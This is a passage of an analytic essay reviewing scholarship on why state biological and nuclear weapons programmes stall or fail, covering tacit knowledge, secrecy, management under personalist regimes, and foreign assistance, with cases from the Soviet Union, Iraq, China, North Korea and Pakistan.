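Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it, and the government sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists Stepnogorsk as a standby production plant in a complex of 47 non-military facilities. But according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, the same senior defence officials ran both the armed forces' laboratories and Biopreparat, the nominally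 civilian organisation to which Stepnogorsk belonged.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, reports that staff at a plant in Kazakhstan could not produce a biological weapon developed in Russia, even though they had received extensive protocols and samples. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original scientists came to work alongside them. Even then, they needed three more years of experiments and tests to adapt the procedure to the plant, the local conditions and the available expertise. It took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon was also transferred from a Russian institute to a plant elsewhere, and its producers needed the designers on site too.

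Britain's bomb project had veterans of Los Alamos but not their papers, while the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk had the original papers but, at first, none of the people who had done the work. Both projects were slow and ended up with something different from the original, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect. Stepnogorsk is the better test in one respect, because it received samples along with the instructions, whereas Britain had to produce its own fissile material, which may explain part of its delay.

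Still, tacit knowledge may not explain the whole five years. Someone could have measured and recorded many of the differences between the two sites. Drug companies, which don't have to hide their work, also face delays and failures when they scale up production of a biological product. No one knows how long Stepnogorsk would have taken without the visitors, who may have saved it ten years or only one.

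In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Kathleen Vogel studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and reached much the same conclusion. Money, recipes, equipment and buildings were not enough, because the necessary skills came from the experience of the people who had done the work. However, Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are close collaborators, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two independent researchers.

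### Four programmes compared

The table compares the four state programmes in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. The sums are estimates from different decades, so only large differences between them mean much.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Iraq | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 60 years | 27 years | 20 years | 12 years |
| People | Thousands, including experienced weapons scientists | Scientists from leading universities, who learned weapons work on the job | About 100, most without weapons experience | Mostly scientists without weapons experience |
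| Spending | $35 billion | $700 million | Over $80 million in the last five years | Over $30 million |
| Results | Several working weapons based on natural organisms, none on engineered ones | A small arsenal, with no missiles to deliver it | Ineffective bombs | Poisons for assassinations |
| Main causes of the shortfall, on her account | Secrecy, fragmentation, political interference | Low priority, divided control, poor coordination | Political violence, lack of expertise, interruptions, secrecy | Lack of expertise, a director who pursued personal gain |

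The Soviet Union spent about fifty times as much on biological weapons as the United States. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains four reviews of the book and a reply by its author, who points out that the two programmes had achieved similar results by the 1960s, although the Soviet one had a twenty-year head start. The head start is a fair point against the Soviet programme, but the fifty-fold difference in spending is not a fair measure of its performance up to the 1960s, because the Soviet total includes a vast expansion in the 1970s and 1980s. The programme's main aim in those two decades was to make weapons from genetically engineered organisms, and it never got beyond exploring them.

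The American shortfall needs a different explanation. In *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2015), a review of the book, biosecurity scientist Kavita Berger describes American weapons scientists as free to exchange ideas with colleagues in other military laboratories, allied countries, universities and companies. The United States also built everything it needed for research, production and testing. Yet in almost three decades it never produced a biological weapon that suited its armed forces.

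Much of the American programme's trouble came from how it was overseen. About a dozen agencies had a say in it, and they disagreed about what the weapons were for. Nobody was responsible for keeping political leaders informed of what the scientists could and could not do, so support was unreliable and projects stopped and started. Spending also suggests that the government never wanted these weapons very much. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, nearly three times what the biological programme spent in its whole existence. The American programme fell short partly because political commitment was weak, so its record is weaker evidence of what a determined government could have done with the same scientists.

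Iraq's regime interfered in its biological weapons programme constantly and often violently. South Africa's political and military leaders left their programme alone, and its director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore argues that failure depends on how a programme's internal organisation combines with outside conditions such as political support, money and foreign help, rather than on any single cause.

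That is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to test. The framework has about eight factors and the book has only five cases, including one terrorist group, so some combination of factors will fit almost any result. Montgomery, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, wanted a table of every case against every factor, which might have shown which conditions were necessary. She replied that the factors interact in complex ways that a table might oversimplify. She may be right, but without such a comparison it is hard to say what result would contradict her theory.

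### How secrecy works against learning

Secret programmes restrict who can work together, which limits what researchers can learn from each other. The Soviet authorities decided against direct links between institutes so that nobody would know too much about the whole programme. Even within their own laboratories, researchers had little chance to talk to colleagues. Groups that had solved a problem often could not help others still struggling with it, and work regularly ran into difficulty when it moved from the laboratory to the factory. Long distances between sites made these problems worse.

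Secrecy also affects hiring. A government that fears leaks may value loyalty more than competence. Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced many of them with members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. In the Soviet Union, KGB officers inside the institutes reported to political leaders on the scientists' progress. Some staff falsified results to avoid punishment. Others told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had carried out orders they knew to be technically hopeless.

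The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, added to these problems. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that members comply, so many people think it weak. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it hindered weapons programmes more than its critics allow, because it drove the remaining ones underground. She reports that in Iraq, in the Soviet Union and in the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, the prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead people to stop work, move equipment or destroy documents. Laboratory staff often change a procedure without recording the change, so if they have to pack up in a hurry, they may be unable to resume where they left off.

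The harm done by secrecy is difficult to measure because the most secretive programmes also belonged to governments that frightened their scientists. Comparisons within one country help separate the two effects. Nolan reports that Soviet results improved when the government relaxed some of its restrictions and let scientists talk more openly. The American programme, also heavily classified in its early years, had similar problems then without Soviet politics. Neither comparison isolates the effect of secrecy. Moscow relaxed the rules for work it particularly wanted, and that work probably got more money and attention as well.

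Commercial biotechnology has also been slow to develop, although civilian firms did not have to hide their work or operate with KGB officers on site. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* describes long-running studies by social scientists, which found that a successful commercial innovation typically took 35 years to mature. Secrecy can therefore explain only part of the weapons programmes' delays.

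A programme can also stay secret from outsiders while letting its own staff share information. Los Alamos did this by bringing its scientists together at one remote site, where Oppenheimer kept the bureaucracy small and encouraged different groups to work together. To do the same for biological weapons today, a government would have to gather many specialists in one place without arousing suspicion. This might be possible, since a biological laboratory gives few outward signs of its purpose. But secrecy would then depend on the silence of everyone who worked there, and a government that feared leaks would be likely to separate its specialists again.

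### Did the programmes fail?

Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, admires Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but complains that it never clearly defines success. She replies that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, not merely contaminate a small area. She agrees that both superpowers met this standard, but they still fell short of their aims. The United States wanted weapons that suited its military plans, and the Soviet Union wanted a new generation of weapons based on engineered organisms.

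An army wants a weapon that it can aim, that acts at a predictable time and that spares its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people can do without most of this, which Hymans thinks should worry us. He points to the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 68 people according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Hymans says the release might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been different, even though, by the book's account, the Soviet Union was still years away from a finished anthrax weapon.

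She answers that Sverdlovsk was an accident involving an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. This fits her definition but does not answer his objection that something short of it could still have killed a great many people. However, the accident happened in a state programme with decades of experience and large resources, so it is poor evidence of what a beginner could do.

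Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme produced anything if it was as badly organised as the book describes. It produced a great deal. Lynn Eden's introduction to the roundtable repeats an enormous estimate of Soviet output from a 1998 *New York Times* report about a defector. The passage she quotes mistakes the plague bacterium for a virus, so the estimate deserves some caution, but none of the reviewers doubts that the programme was huge.

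Hymans suggests that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may have contributed to its successes by letting scientists escape some of Moscow's attention, whereas the hundred or so people in Iraq's programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this, pointing out that the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every Soviet facility, and that the country had lost many of its competent biologists to political persecution under Stalin. She credits the programme's successes partly to the country's long history of research and partly to a few facility directors and politicians who overcame these conditions.

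That reply supports part of Hymans's argument. Berger's review for the Arms Control Association describes one such director, who kept political pressure away from his institute, encouraged his staff to solve problems together and let them communicate with foreign scientists. His institute evidently had some of the independence Hymans means. Hymans and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still disagree about fragmentation, which she blames for preventing the better institutes from passing on what they had learned. Both could be right, since a barrier between institutes can keep out interference as well as useful knowledge.

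Montgomery notes that the Soviet programme had so many problems that we cannot infer from its failure with engineered organisms whether genetic engineering would help a better-run programme. Genetic engineering was also new, having begun only in the 1970s, and civilian laboratories were still working out basic methods in the 1980s. A programme with good management and later tools might have got further.

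South Africa's programme may not have failed. According to Hymans, its main task was to develop weapons for assassination, and death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may well be right that the programme could not have produced anything more ambitious, but Hymans doubts that the government would have organised it the same way if it had wanted a weapon of mass destruction.

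The American programme ended because President Nixon closed it in 1969. He made that decision more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, although Eden's introduction attributes the closure to the treaty. The programme's results therefore show how far it had got by 1969, when its veterans thought they had only recently learned to do the job properly. With ten more years of steady support, it might have produced the weapons the armed forces wanted, or it might only have gone through more reorganisations.

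The evidence is incomplete. Berger warns that the West knew very little about the Soviet programme between 1972 and 1989, when the first of its scientists defected to Britain, and that much of today's knowledge emerged after 1991. Some of what we know about its planning comes second-hand from Biopreparat scientists, who heard it from military colleagues. The interviews have limits too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that when she asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he first said it would be easy, then changed his mind after she asked him to think through each stage. She heard much the same from Americans. Perhaps experts forget how much they know until somebody makes them spell it out, as the theory of tacit knowledge would predict. But people who have to list every difficulty in a job may also come to think it harder than it is.

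Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks these weapons are hard to make but not impossible. She disagreed strongly when Montgomery suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that if they are so hard to make, the United States might let its enemies waste their money on them. She replied that two countries had succeeded, and that a hostile government left alone would have the continuity and stability it needs to learn.

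### The scientists left behind

Western fears of an exodus of Soviet weapons scientists extended to the biologists. Vogel's findings suggest that losing a single scientist was less dangerous than losing a group. One emigrant has only part of the necessary knowledge, and the laboratory they join may have none of the rest. Several former colleagues who moved together would bring much more of it. At Stepnogorsk, a visiting team greatly helped people who already had the documents.

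The United States responded by paying many of these scientists to do peaceful research, usually at their old institutes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book criticises this policy for keeping many of the same people working together on the same dangerous organisms, when their skills would otherwise have faded. She would have preferred to help the scientists leave the field. However, scientists who left their institutes would have been harder to track, and some might have found worse employers.

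A scientist who was 35 when the programme ended in the early 1990s is now close to 70. If Vogel is right that the critical skills lay in the experience of such scientists, most of those skills will soon be lost, except where the scientists have trained successors.

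## How do management and political institutions slow a weapons programme?

Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, blames bad management for the poor record of nuclear projects begun since 1970, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames it for the shortfalls of biological ones. He lists 17 countries that launched a dedicated nuclear weapons project. All seven that began between the 1940s and the 1960s got the bomb, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria ended up without a bomb. Iran, whose project he dates from 1985, still had none in June 2026, according to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026). Bleek's overall success rate of about 60% therefore combines a very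 good early record with a poor later one.

Hymans counts a project as starting when a government decides to pursue the bomb and ending when it first tests one successfully, deploys untested weapons, or decides to give up. He leaves out governments that only explored the idea. His list comes from two other political scientists, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, with a few changes. He removed Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and he added Yugoslavia because President Tito directly ordered one in 1974. These two changes leave the totals the same, because each country was listed as starting after 1970 and neither got the bomb.

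### How steep is the decline?

Hymans calls his data "hardly unimpeachable" but says that other lists show the same trend. They do, though less dramatically. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, print two sets of dates. In the first, an updated version of Singh and Way's list, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan all began pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1960s and never acquired them. On that list, seven of the ten early projects succeeded, compared with three of the nine later ones. In the second, which comes from Jo and Gartzke, Sweden and Yugoslavia are early failures, and seven of the nine early projects succeeded, compared with three of the ten later ones. The later projects did poorly on all three lists, but only Hymans's list gives the early ones a perfect record.

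The average durations also depend on which dates are used. Hymans ends India's project in 1974, when it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, but in the updated list India acquired weapons only in 1988. With the updated dates (and 1942 as the American start), the early successes took about nine years on average and the later ones about 15, so the gap shrinks from ten years to six. The later average also comes from only three countries. On Hymans's chart, South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

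Still, none of these figures is what we would expect if the spread of knowledge had made the bomb easier to build. Most of the later projects also started with an advantage over the American, Soviet and British ones, which began with almost no experience of nuclear technology. The later countries had mostly run at least a research reactor for years before deciding to build a bomb.

### Why pressure from above can backfire

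Hymans argues that a nuclear weapons project needs many scientists, engineers and technicians to be inventive and meticulous for years, and that a ruler cannot get this from them simply by giving orders. In his reply to reviewers in McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, he says good management means giving them ample resources, letting them control their own work, and winning their commitment to the project, most likely by appealing to national pride.

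Leaders can help a weapons programme by inspiring the staff and removing obstacles, but Hymans (2012) argues in *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency* that they harm it when they dictate technical choices and deadlines. People who work mainly out of fear or greed stop behaving like professionals. They avoid attention, tell their superiors what they want to hear and blame one another for delays. These problems get worse if the ruler responds by pushing harder.

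Hymans borrows a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber to explain why some rulers meddle and others do not. In a "legal-rational" state, officials hold their posts under settled rules, which limit what a leader can do to them. In a "neo-patrimonial" state, ministries and job titles exist, but careers depend on the ruler's favour, so even technical decisions become political. Most states lie between these extremes.

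This distinction differs from those between democracies and dictatorships or rich and poor countries. Stalin's government was brutal, but the historian David Holloway found that Soviet physicists kept much of their autonomy inside the bomb project. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, points out that China built a bomb in the years around a famine, while Iraq and Libya spent large sums of oil money and failed.

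Hymans thinks this explains the decline. Most of the early projects were in developed countries with competent bureaucracies, but since the mid-1960s most of the countries seeking the bomb have been developing countries. Because the two changes happened together, it is hard to tell whether weak institutions or something else about the later period caused the failures. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, lists ten countries on Hymans's list that scored low on an index of government capacity. The table combines that list with the starting dates.

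| | Began before 1970 | Began in 1970 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Low government capacity | 2 of 2 got the bomb (China, India) | 2 of 8 (Pakistan and North Korea succeeded; Iran undecided) |
| All others | 5 of 5 (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Israel) | 1 of 2 (South Africa succeeded, South Korea did not) |

Countries with weak institutions succeeded as reliably as the rest before 1970, and hardly any country with strong institutions tried after that. Hymans disputes India's place in the table because he considers its institutions in the 1960s and 1970s unusually strong for a developing country. Moving India would leave China's as the only early project under weak institutions, so there would be even less evidence about such projects.

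The obvious alternative explanation for the slowdown is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Hymans replies that the treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments tightened export controls and inspectors began to investigate more actively. By then the slowdown had lasted at least twenty years. This argument works well for the projects of the 1970s and 1980s, but not for Syria's, which began around 2001.

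It doesn't deal with South Korea either. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, concluded that neo-patrimonial government is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, and Hymans welcomed this as a fair summary of what he was trying to prove. Yet South Korea is not among Fuhrmann's ten and never got the bomb. Bleek and Lorber used South Korea to study how American protection discourages allies from seeking nuclear weapons. Hymans's "failures" are all projects that governments abandoned, some perhaps because they no longer needed a bomb. Fuhrmann suggests that this was partly true of Brazil, whose security had improved.

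Hymans also found a correlation of −0.57 across his cases between government capacity and how long projects took or how badly they went, which would account for about a third of the variation. The book gave the figure as 0.77, and he corrected it in the roundtable. He calls the index crude, puts little weight on the result, and relies mainly on his histories of individual countries.

### Iraq: too much control, or too little?

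Iraq is Hymans's main example of bad management. Before 1981, Saddam Hussein had repeatedly dismissed and jailed officials and scientists in the nuclear programme. In June 1981, Israel bombed the half-built Osiraq reactor. Saddam then committed himself to building a weapon and released the country's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who was under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. The attack had wounded the scientists' national pride, and Hymans says they made good progress for a while.

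Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of the book, dates this to May 1987. Kamel set rival teams against each other, made them repeat work others had finished, and demanded changes of technical direction that wasted earlier effort. When he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take, Obeidi thought two years but was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part broke on its first test. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion and had no weapons-grade uranium. In Hymans's view, the programme had already collapsed from within, and it made little difference that American bombs mostly missed its sites.

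The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer spent a decade on archival research and fieldwork on Iraq and Libya, and summarises her book in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. She concludes instead that scientists ran the Iraqi programme without interference from Saddam for most of its history. He knew no nuclear science, they told him only part of the truth, and he had no clear picture of their progress. In 1985, his leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, which Kamel ran. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the nuclear weapons programme as well.

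Even Kamel had less control than his reputation suggests. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays but never carried out the threat. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that the programme had begun to make progress after its reorganisation and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

She and Hymans both blame weak institutions, but they describe almost opposite problems. In Hymans's account, scientists need protection from a ruler who interferes too much. She describes a ruler who cannot find out what his scientists are doing, because he has weakened the institutions that could plan and check their work. If she is right, leaving the scientists alone would not have been enough, because somebody competent also had to review their results.

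Events from 1981 to 1987 support her account. Kampani points out that Saddam largely left the scientists alone in that period, yet they did not come close to building a bomb. Kampani blames Jafar's own authoritarian style, along with Iraq's shortage of skilled people and weak industry. Hymans answers that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks", even before Kamel arrived. That may be true, but it probably overstates how much Saddam interfered during those six years.

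It is harder to decide whether Iraq was close to a bomb in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it was, but Hymans thinks its workers were too exhausted, cynical and divided to finish the job, whatever equipment they had. Neither view can be tested, because the war interrupted the programme. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq would have taken about 13 years, which is slow by early standards but quicker than Pakistan on Hymans's dates. Iraq, which Hymans counts among his six failures, would then be a slow project that the war cut short.

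Kampani also asks why Iraq's institutions would ruin only the nuclear programme, when the same Iraqi regime built ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The biological part of this objection is weak, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judged Iraq's biological bombs ineffective. The objection is stronger for missiles and chemical weapons. But chemical weapons depend more on ordinary industry and less on new research, so perhaps bad management does more damage to a project that requires more learning. Hymans agreed that comparing technologies within one country would be a good way to test his theory.

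### China, Yugoslavia and Argentina

Of the countries that got the bomb, China is the hardest for the theory to explain, because Mao regularly overrode his own officials. Hymans chose to study it closely for that reason. Kampani says there was more political interference in the bomb project in Mao's China than in Saddam's Iraq.

Hymans gives two reasons why China's bomb project succeeded. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran it, was a gifted manager and a political survivor who protected his scientists from interference. The Chinese state was also divided between a faction around Mao, which wanted personal rule, and one around President Liu Shaoqi, which wanted the more orderly bureaucracy that China had copied from the Soviet Union. The project did exceptionally well when Liu's side was strong but ran into trouble when Mao's was. Mao's passion for the bomb therefore both helped and endangered the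 people building it.

This is a reasonable reading of Chinese politics, and historians can test it, since progress should rise and fall with the factions. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because any success under bad institutions can be attributed to a strong manager. Hymans accepts that "institutions are not destiny" and says his theory always included both levels. Kampani is unconvinced. He notes that China's submarine-launched missile, which suffered badly from Maoist politics, took nearly two decades to mature even after Mao, when Chinese institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get.

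Tito started Yugoslavia's nuclear programme in the 1940s, but it was poorly organised and lost many of its scientists to the West. When India tested its device in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb too, but they never did. Kampani objects that this case is mostly about emigration and involves little meddling. He has a point, although scientists are more likely to leave a badly run programme than a good one. Better pay abroad could also explain why they left, and Hymans's evidence does not rule that out.

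In Argentina, Juan Perón alienated the country's physicists after the Second World War and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian who claimed to know valuable nuclear secrets. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Scientists around the world laughed, and Perón realised he had backed a man Hymans describes as part con man and part madman. Hymans's statistics on weapons projects do not include Argentina.

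Perón's mistake resembles Saddam's ignorance more than Kamel's bullying. He gave Richter plenty of freedom but had nobody he trusted to check Richter's claims. Kampani thinks this is the central problem in states with weak institutions. Politicians cannot judge experts themselves, so they need other experts to do it. Secrecy makes this harder, because the government keeps a secret weapons project away from the bodies that would normally review it.

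### The rulers who most want the bomb

Way and Weeks help to explain why so many badly governed countries start weapons programmes. They study "personalist" regimes, in which one person dominates the state and neither the army nor a ruling party can restrain him. Such regimes overlap with neo-patrimonial ones, but Way and Weeks classify Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist, because he dominated it, and not as neo-patrimonial, because it had a highly developed bureaucracy.

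Their paper, a draft from January 2012, covers 1946 to 2009. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% or 7% of the years in which such regimes existed, depending on whose programme dates they use. For all other governments, the figure was 2.7% or 2.1%.

Personalist rulers may be more likely to seek nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, such a ruler fears being overthrown, both from abroad and from within. A strong conventional army would protect him from foreign enemies, but its generals might turn on him. Nuclear weapons promise similar protection but rely on scientists, who are unlikely to stage a coup. Second, fewer people can stop him. No party or parliament can object to the cost, and he can use foreign condemnation to blame outsiders for the country's problems.

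The difference might simply reflect incompetence, because a regime that spends thirty years failing to build a bomb adds more years to the count than one that succeeds in five. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began. In one version of this test, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another government to start a programme in a given year. This result is less certain than the first because so few countries have started a programme.

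They expect personalist regimes to be inefficient at building weapons but do not calculate how often such regimes succeed. Of the countries they explicitly describe as personalist, the Soviet Union under Stalin, China under Mao and North Korea got the bomb, while Iraq, Libya and Syria did not. These six are only examples, but three successes is a better record than one might expect from Hymans's theory.

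If Way and Weeks are right about motives, some of the decline in the success rate since 1970 may have little to do with the bomb becoming harder to build. Well-governed countries mostly stopped trying, while rulers with strong personal reasons kept trying even when their chances were poor. That change in who was trying would have lowered the success rate even if each country's own chances had stayed the same.

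### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan and North Korea are among Fuhrmann's ten weakly governed countries, yet both have nuclear weapons. Hymans can answer that their programmes were slow, as his theory predicts. That is a fair defence of the claim that bad management delays programmes, but it weakens the claim that bad management makes them fail.

In North Korea's case, even the delay is hard to attribute to management. Hymans dates the project from 1980 and ends it in 2009, because he thinks the first test, in 2006, was unsuccessful. But in 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its main nuclear facilities in return for fuel oil, power reactors and better relations, and the agreement lasted until 2002. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) recounts that the country secretly began work on uranium enrichment during this period, so the project did not stop altogether.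 Still, for about eight of the project's 29 years, North Korea had agreed not to run the plants that could supply its plutonium.

The same article argues that most academic theories gave North Korea little chance, whether they emphasised its poverty, its type of government or the threat of attack. It recommends paying more attention to whether a country can withstand foreign pressure. Braut-Hegghammer stresses leaders' choices. In her view, countries that must rely on themselves may start with inferior technology but are better prepared in the long run than those that buy it ready-made. North Korea had asked the Soviet Union and China for help with a weapon, and both had refused.

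According to 38 North, South Korea's refusal to risk a war was the decisive factor. In June 1994, President Kim Young-sam learned of an American plan to bomb North Korea's nuclear facilities and pleaded with President Clinton to call it off. His two successors also opposed military action. Israel, by contrast, attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Iraq is a weak comparison, since Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the 1981 attack made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. The war over Kuwait ended his programme ten years later.

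But 38 North's argument suggests how bad management and outside prevention could work together. A slow project gives other countries more time to notice it and act, and gives the ruler more time to start a disastrous war. Iraq ran out of time in 1991. North Korea was slower still, but its neighbour was unwilling to fight and China shielded it from the harshest sanctions.

### Judging managers after the event

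All of Hymans's case studies are open to hindsight bias. A historian who knows that a project failed will find plenty of evidence of bad management, since every large project has quarrels, wasted money and missed deadlines. Los Alamos had to abandon its original plutonium bomb design in 1944, and if the Manhattan Project had failed, that might now look like a typical result of poor planning.

Scholars disagree about Jafar's part in the failure. Hymans presents him as a professional whom Kamel prevented from doing his job, while Kampani holds Jafar's own methods partly responsible. Hymans says he judged institutions by weighing many kinds of evidence, including the views of specialists on each country. He thinks this made his judgements accurate, but he acknowledges that others would find the procedure hard to repeat. Montgomery has since built a measure of neo-patrimonialism from an existing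 dataset on political systems. Hymans calls it an important advance because it relies less on one scholar's reading of each case, though he would still like a more direct measure.

A project's outcome can also distort judgements of a leader's will. Some analysts say that projects fail because leaders lose interest, while Hymans thinks that leaders lose interest because their projects are going badly. He adds that France's project did well with only lukewarm political support. Fuhrmann replies that it is hard to explain the speed of the Manhattan Project without the Second World War. Both patterns probably occur, and after a project has ended it is difficult to say whether the loss of interest or the poor progress came first.

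Hymans has made two forecasts, which avoid the problem of hindsight. In 2013 he endorsed the view that Pakistan and North Korea were unlikely to expand or improve their arsenals in the near term. By the end of 2017, North Korea had tested a thermonuclear weapon and missiles with the range to reach the United States. Its institutions apparently did not stop it from learning quickly once it had a working bomb.

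His other forecast has proved more accurate. In 2012, when many American and Israeli officials expected an Iranian bomb by 2015, he wrote that Iran might need a very long time or never succeed, because its rulers valued loyalty above competence. Fourteen years later, Iran still has no bomb. But he had also advised other countries to leave the programme alone and let Iran's leaders ruin it. Israel instead went to war with Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, so nobody will know whether mismanagement alone would have stopped the programme.

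## Does foreign help or bought equipment speed a programme?

A government whose scientists are struggling may try to buy the technology abroad. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, gives four reasons why foreign help should shorten a nuclear weapons programme. The recipient can copy a design that already works. The supplier's staff can bring tacit knowledge that saves a good deal of trial and error. Importing a plant can cost less than building an industry, especially if the supplier has strategic reasons to charge little. And the recipient may finish the work before other countries can stop it.

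France's help to Israel fits this pattern well. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb but had few ways left to prevent one by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the work had gone.

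Kroenig uses "sensitive nuclear assistance" to mean help with designing or building a weapon, the supply of significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He excludes missiles, scientific exchanges, and research and power reactors.

### Twelve recipients, four bombs

The table shows the recipients Kroenig identified and whether they have acquired nuclear weapons.

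| Recipient | First sensitive help | Supplier | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | First test in 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | First weapon by 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | First weapon in 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | None |
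| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | First test in 2006 |

Pakistan and Iran each had two suppliers. Counting each supplier separately gives fourteen transfers. Montgomery's figure of at least fourteen probably comes from this count, since he takes it from Kroenig's later book.

Four of the twelve recipients acquired nuclear weapons. Of those that did not, Japan, Taiwan, Egypt and Algeria are not among the 17 countries that Hymans lists as having launched a weapons project, so their lack of a bomb is weak evidence of whether help works. Kroenig compared recipients with other countries, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and allowing for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. In any given year, a country that had received sensitive help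 was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as one that had not. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, a recipient was about four times as likely to do so. When he compared recipients only with the most similar non-recipients, the estimate rose to about thirteen times.

These are large effects, but they depend on very few countries. North Korea got its bomb after the period Kroenig studied, which leaves China, Israel and Pakistan as the only successful recipients. Removing any one of them does not change the result, but removing any two makes it statistically insignificant. Kroenig rightly says this is unsurprising, because only one success then remains, but it also means that the statistics add less to the histories of these three countries than they seem to.

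Suppliers also choose whom to help. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that they do so mostly for strategic reasons, not for money. They tend to help countries that share an enemy with them and that they are too weak to invade. A country with a dangerous enemy has good reason to want the bomb, so the recipients might have tried harder than most even without help. Kroenig's figures account for whether a country had a long-running rival, but not for how determined its government was.

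Another weakness probably makes help look less effective than it can be. Kroenig records only whether a country ever received sensitive help, so Iraq, which by his own account received little, counts the same as Israel, which received almost everything. He also lists Egypt as a recipient of French help, although he describes it as a country that failed because no supplier would help it.

Industrial capacity had a larger effect than foreign help in the same analysis. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than a certain amount of electricity was about thirty times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as one that did not meet both conditions. Countries that received help with ordinary research or power reactors were no more likely to get the bomb, and may have been less likely. Kroenig suggests that they accepted civil nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, an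 exchange the Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed to encourage.

Scholars disagree about how much Chinese help sped up Pakistan's programme, even though it is one of the three successes. Kroenig stresses that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working, and cites the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without Chinese plans. Dennis, relying on press reports, says that China gave Pakistan bomb plans and some weapons-grade uranium in 1982, but thinks this hardly sped up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb. By Kroenig's dates, they needed another eight years. Both accounts could be largely true, because technicians who stay until a plant runs pass on tacit knowledge that plans alone do not convey. But nobody knows how much longer Pakistan would have needed without the plans.

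### What Khan sold

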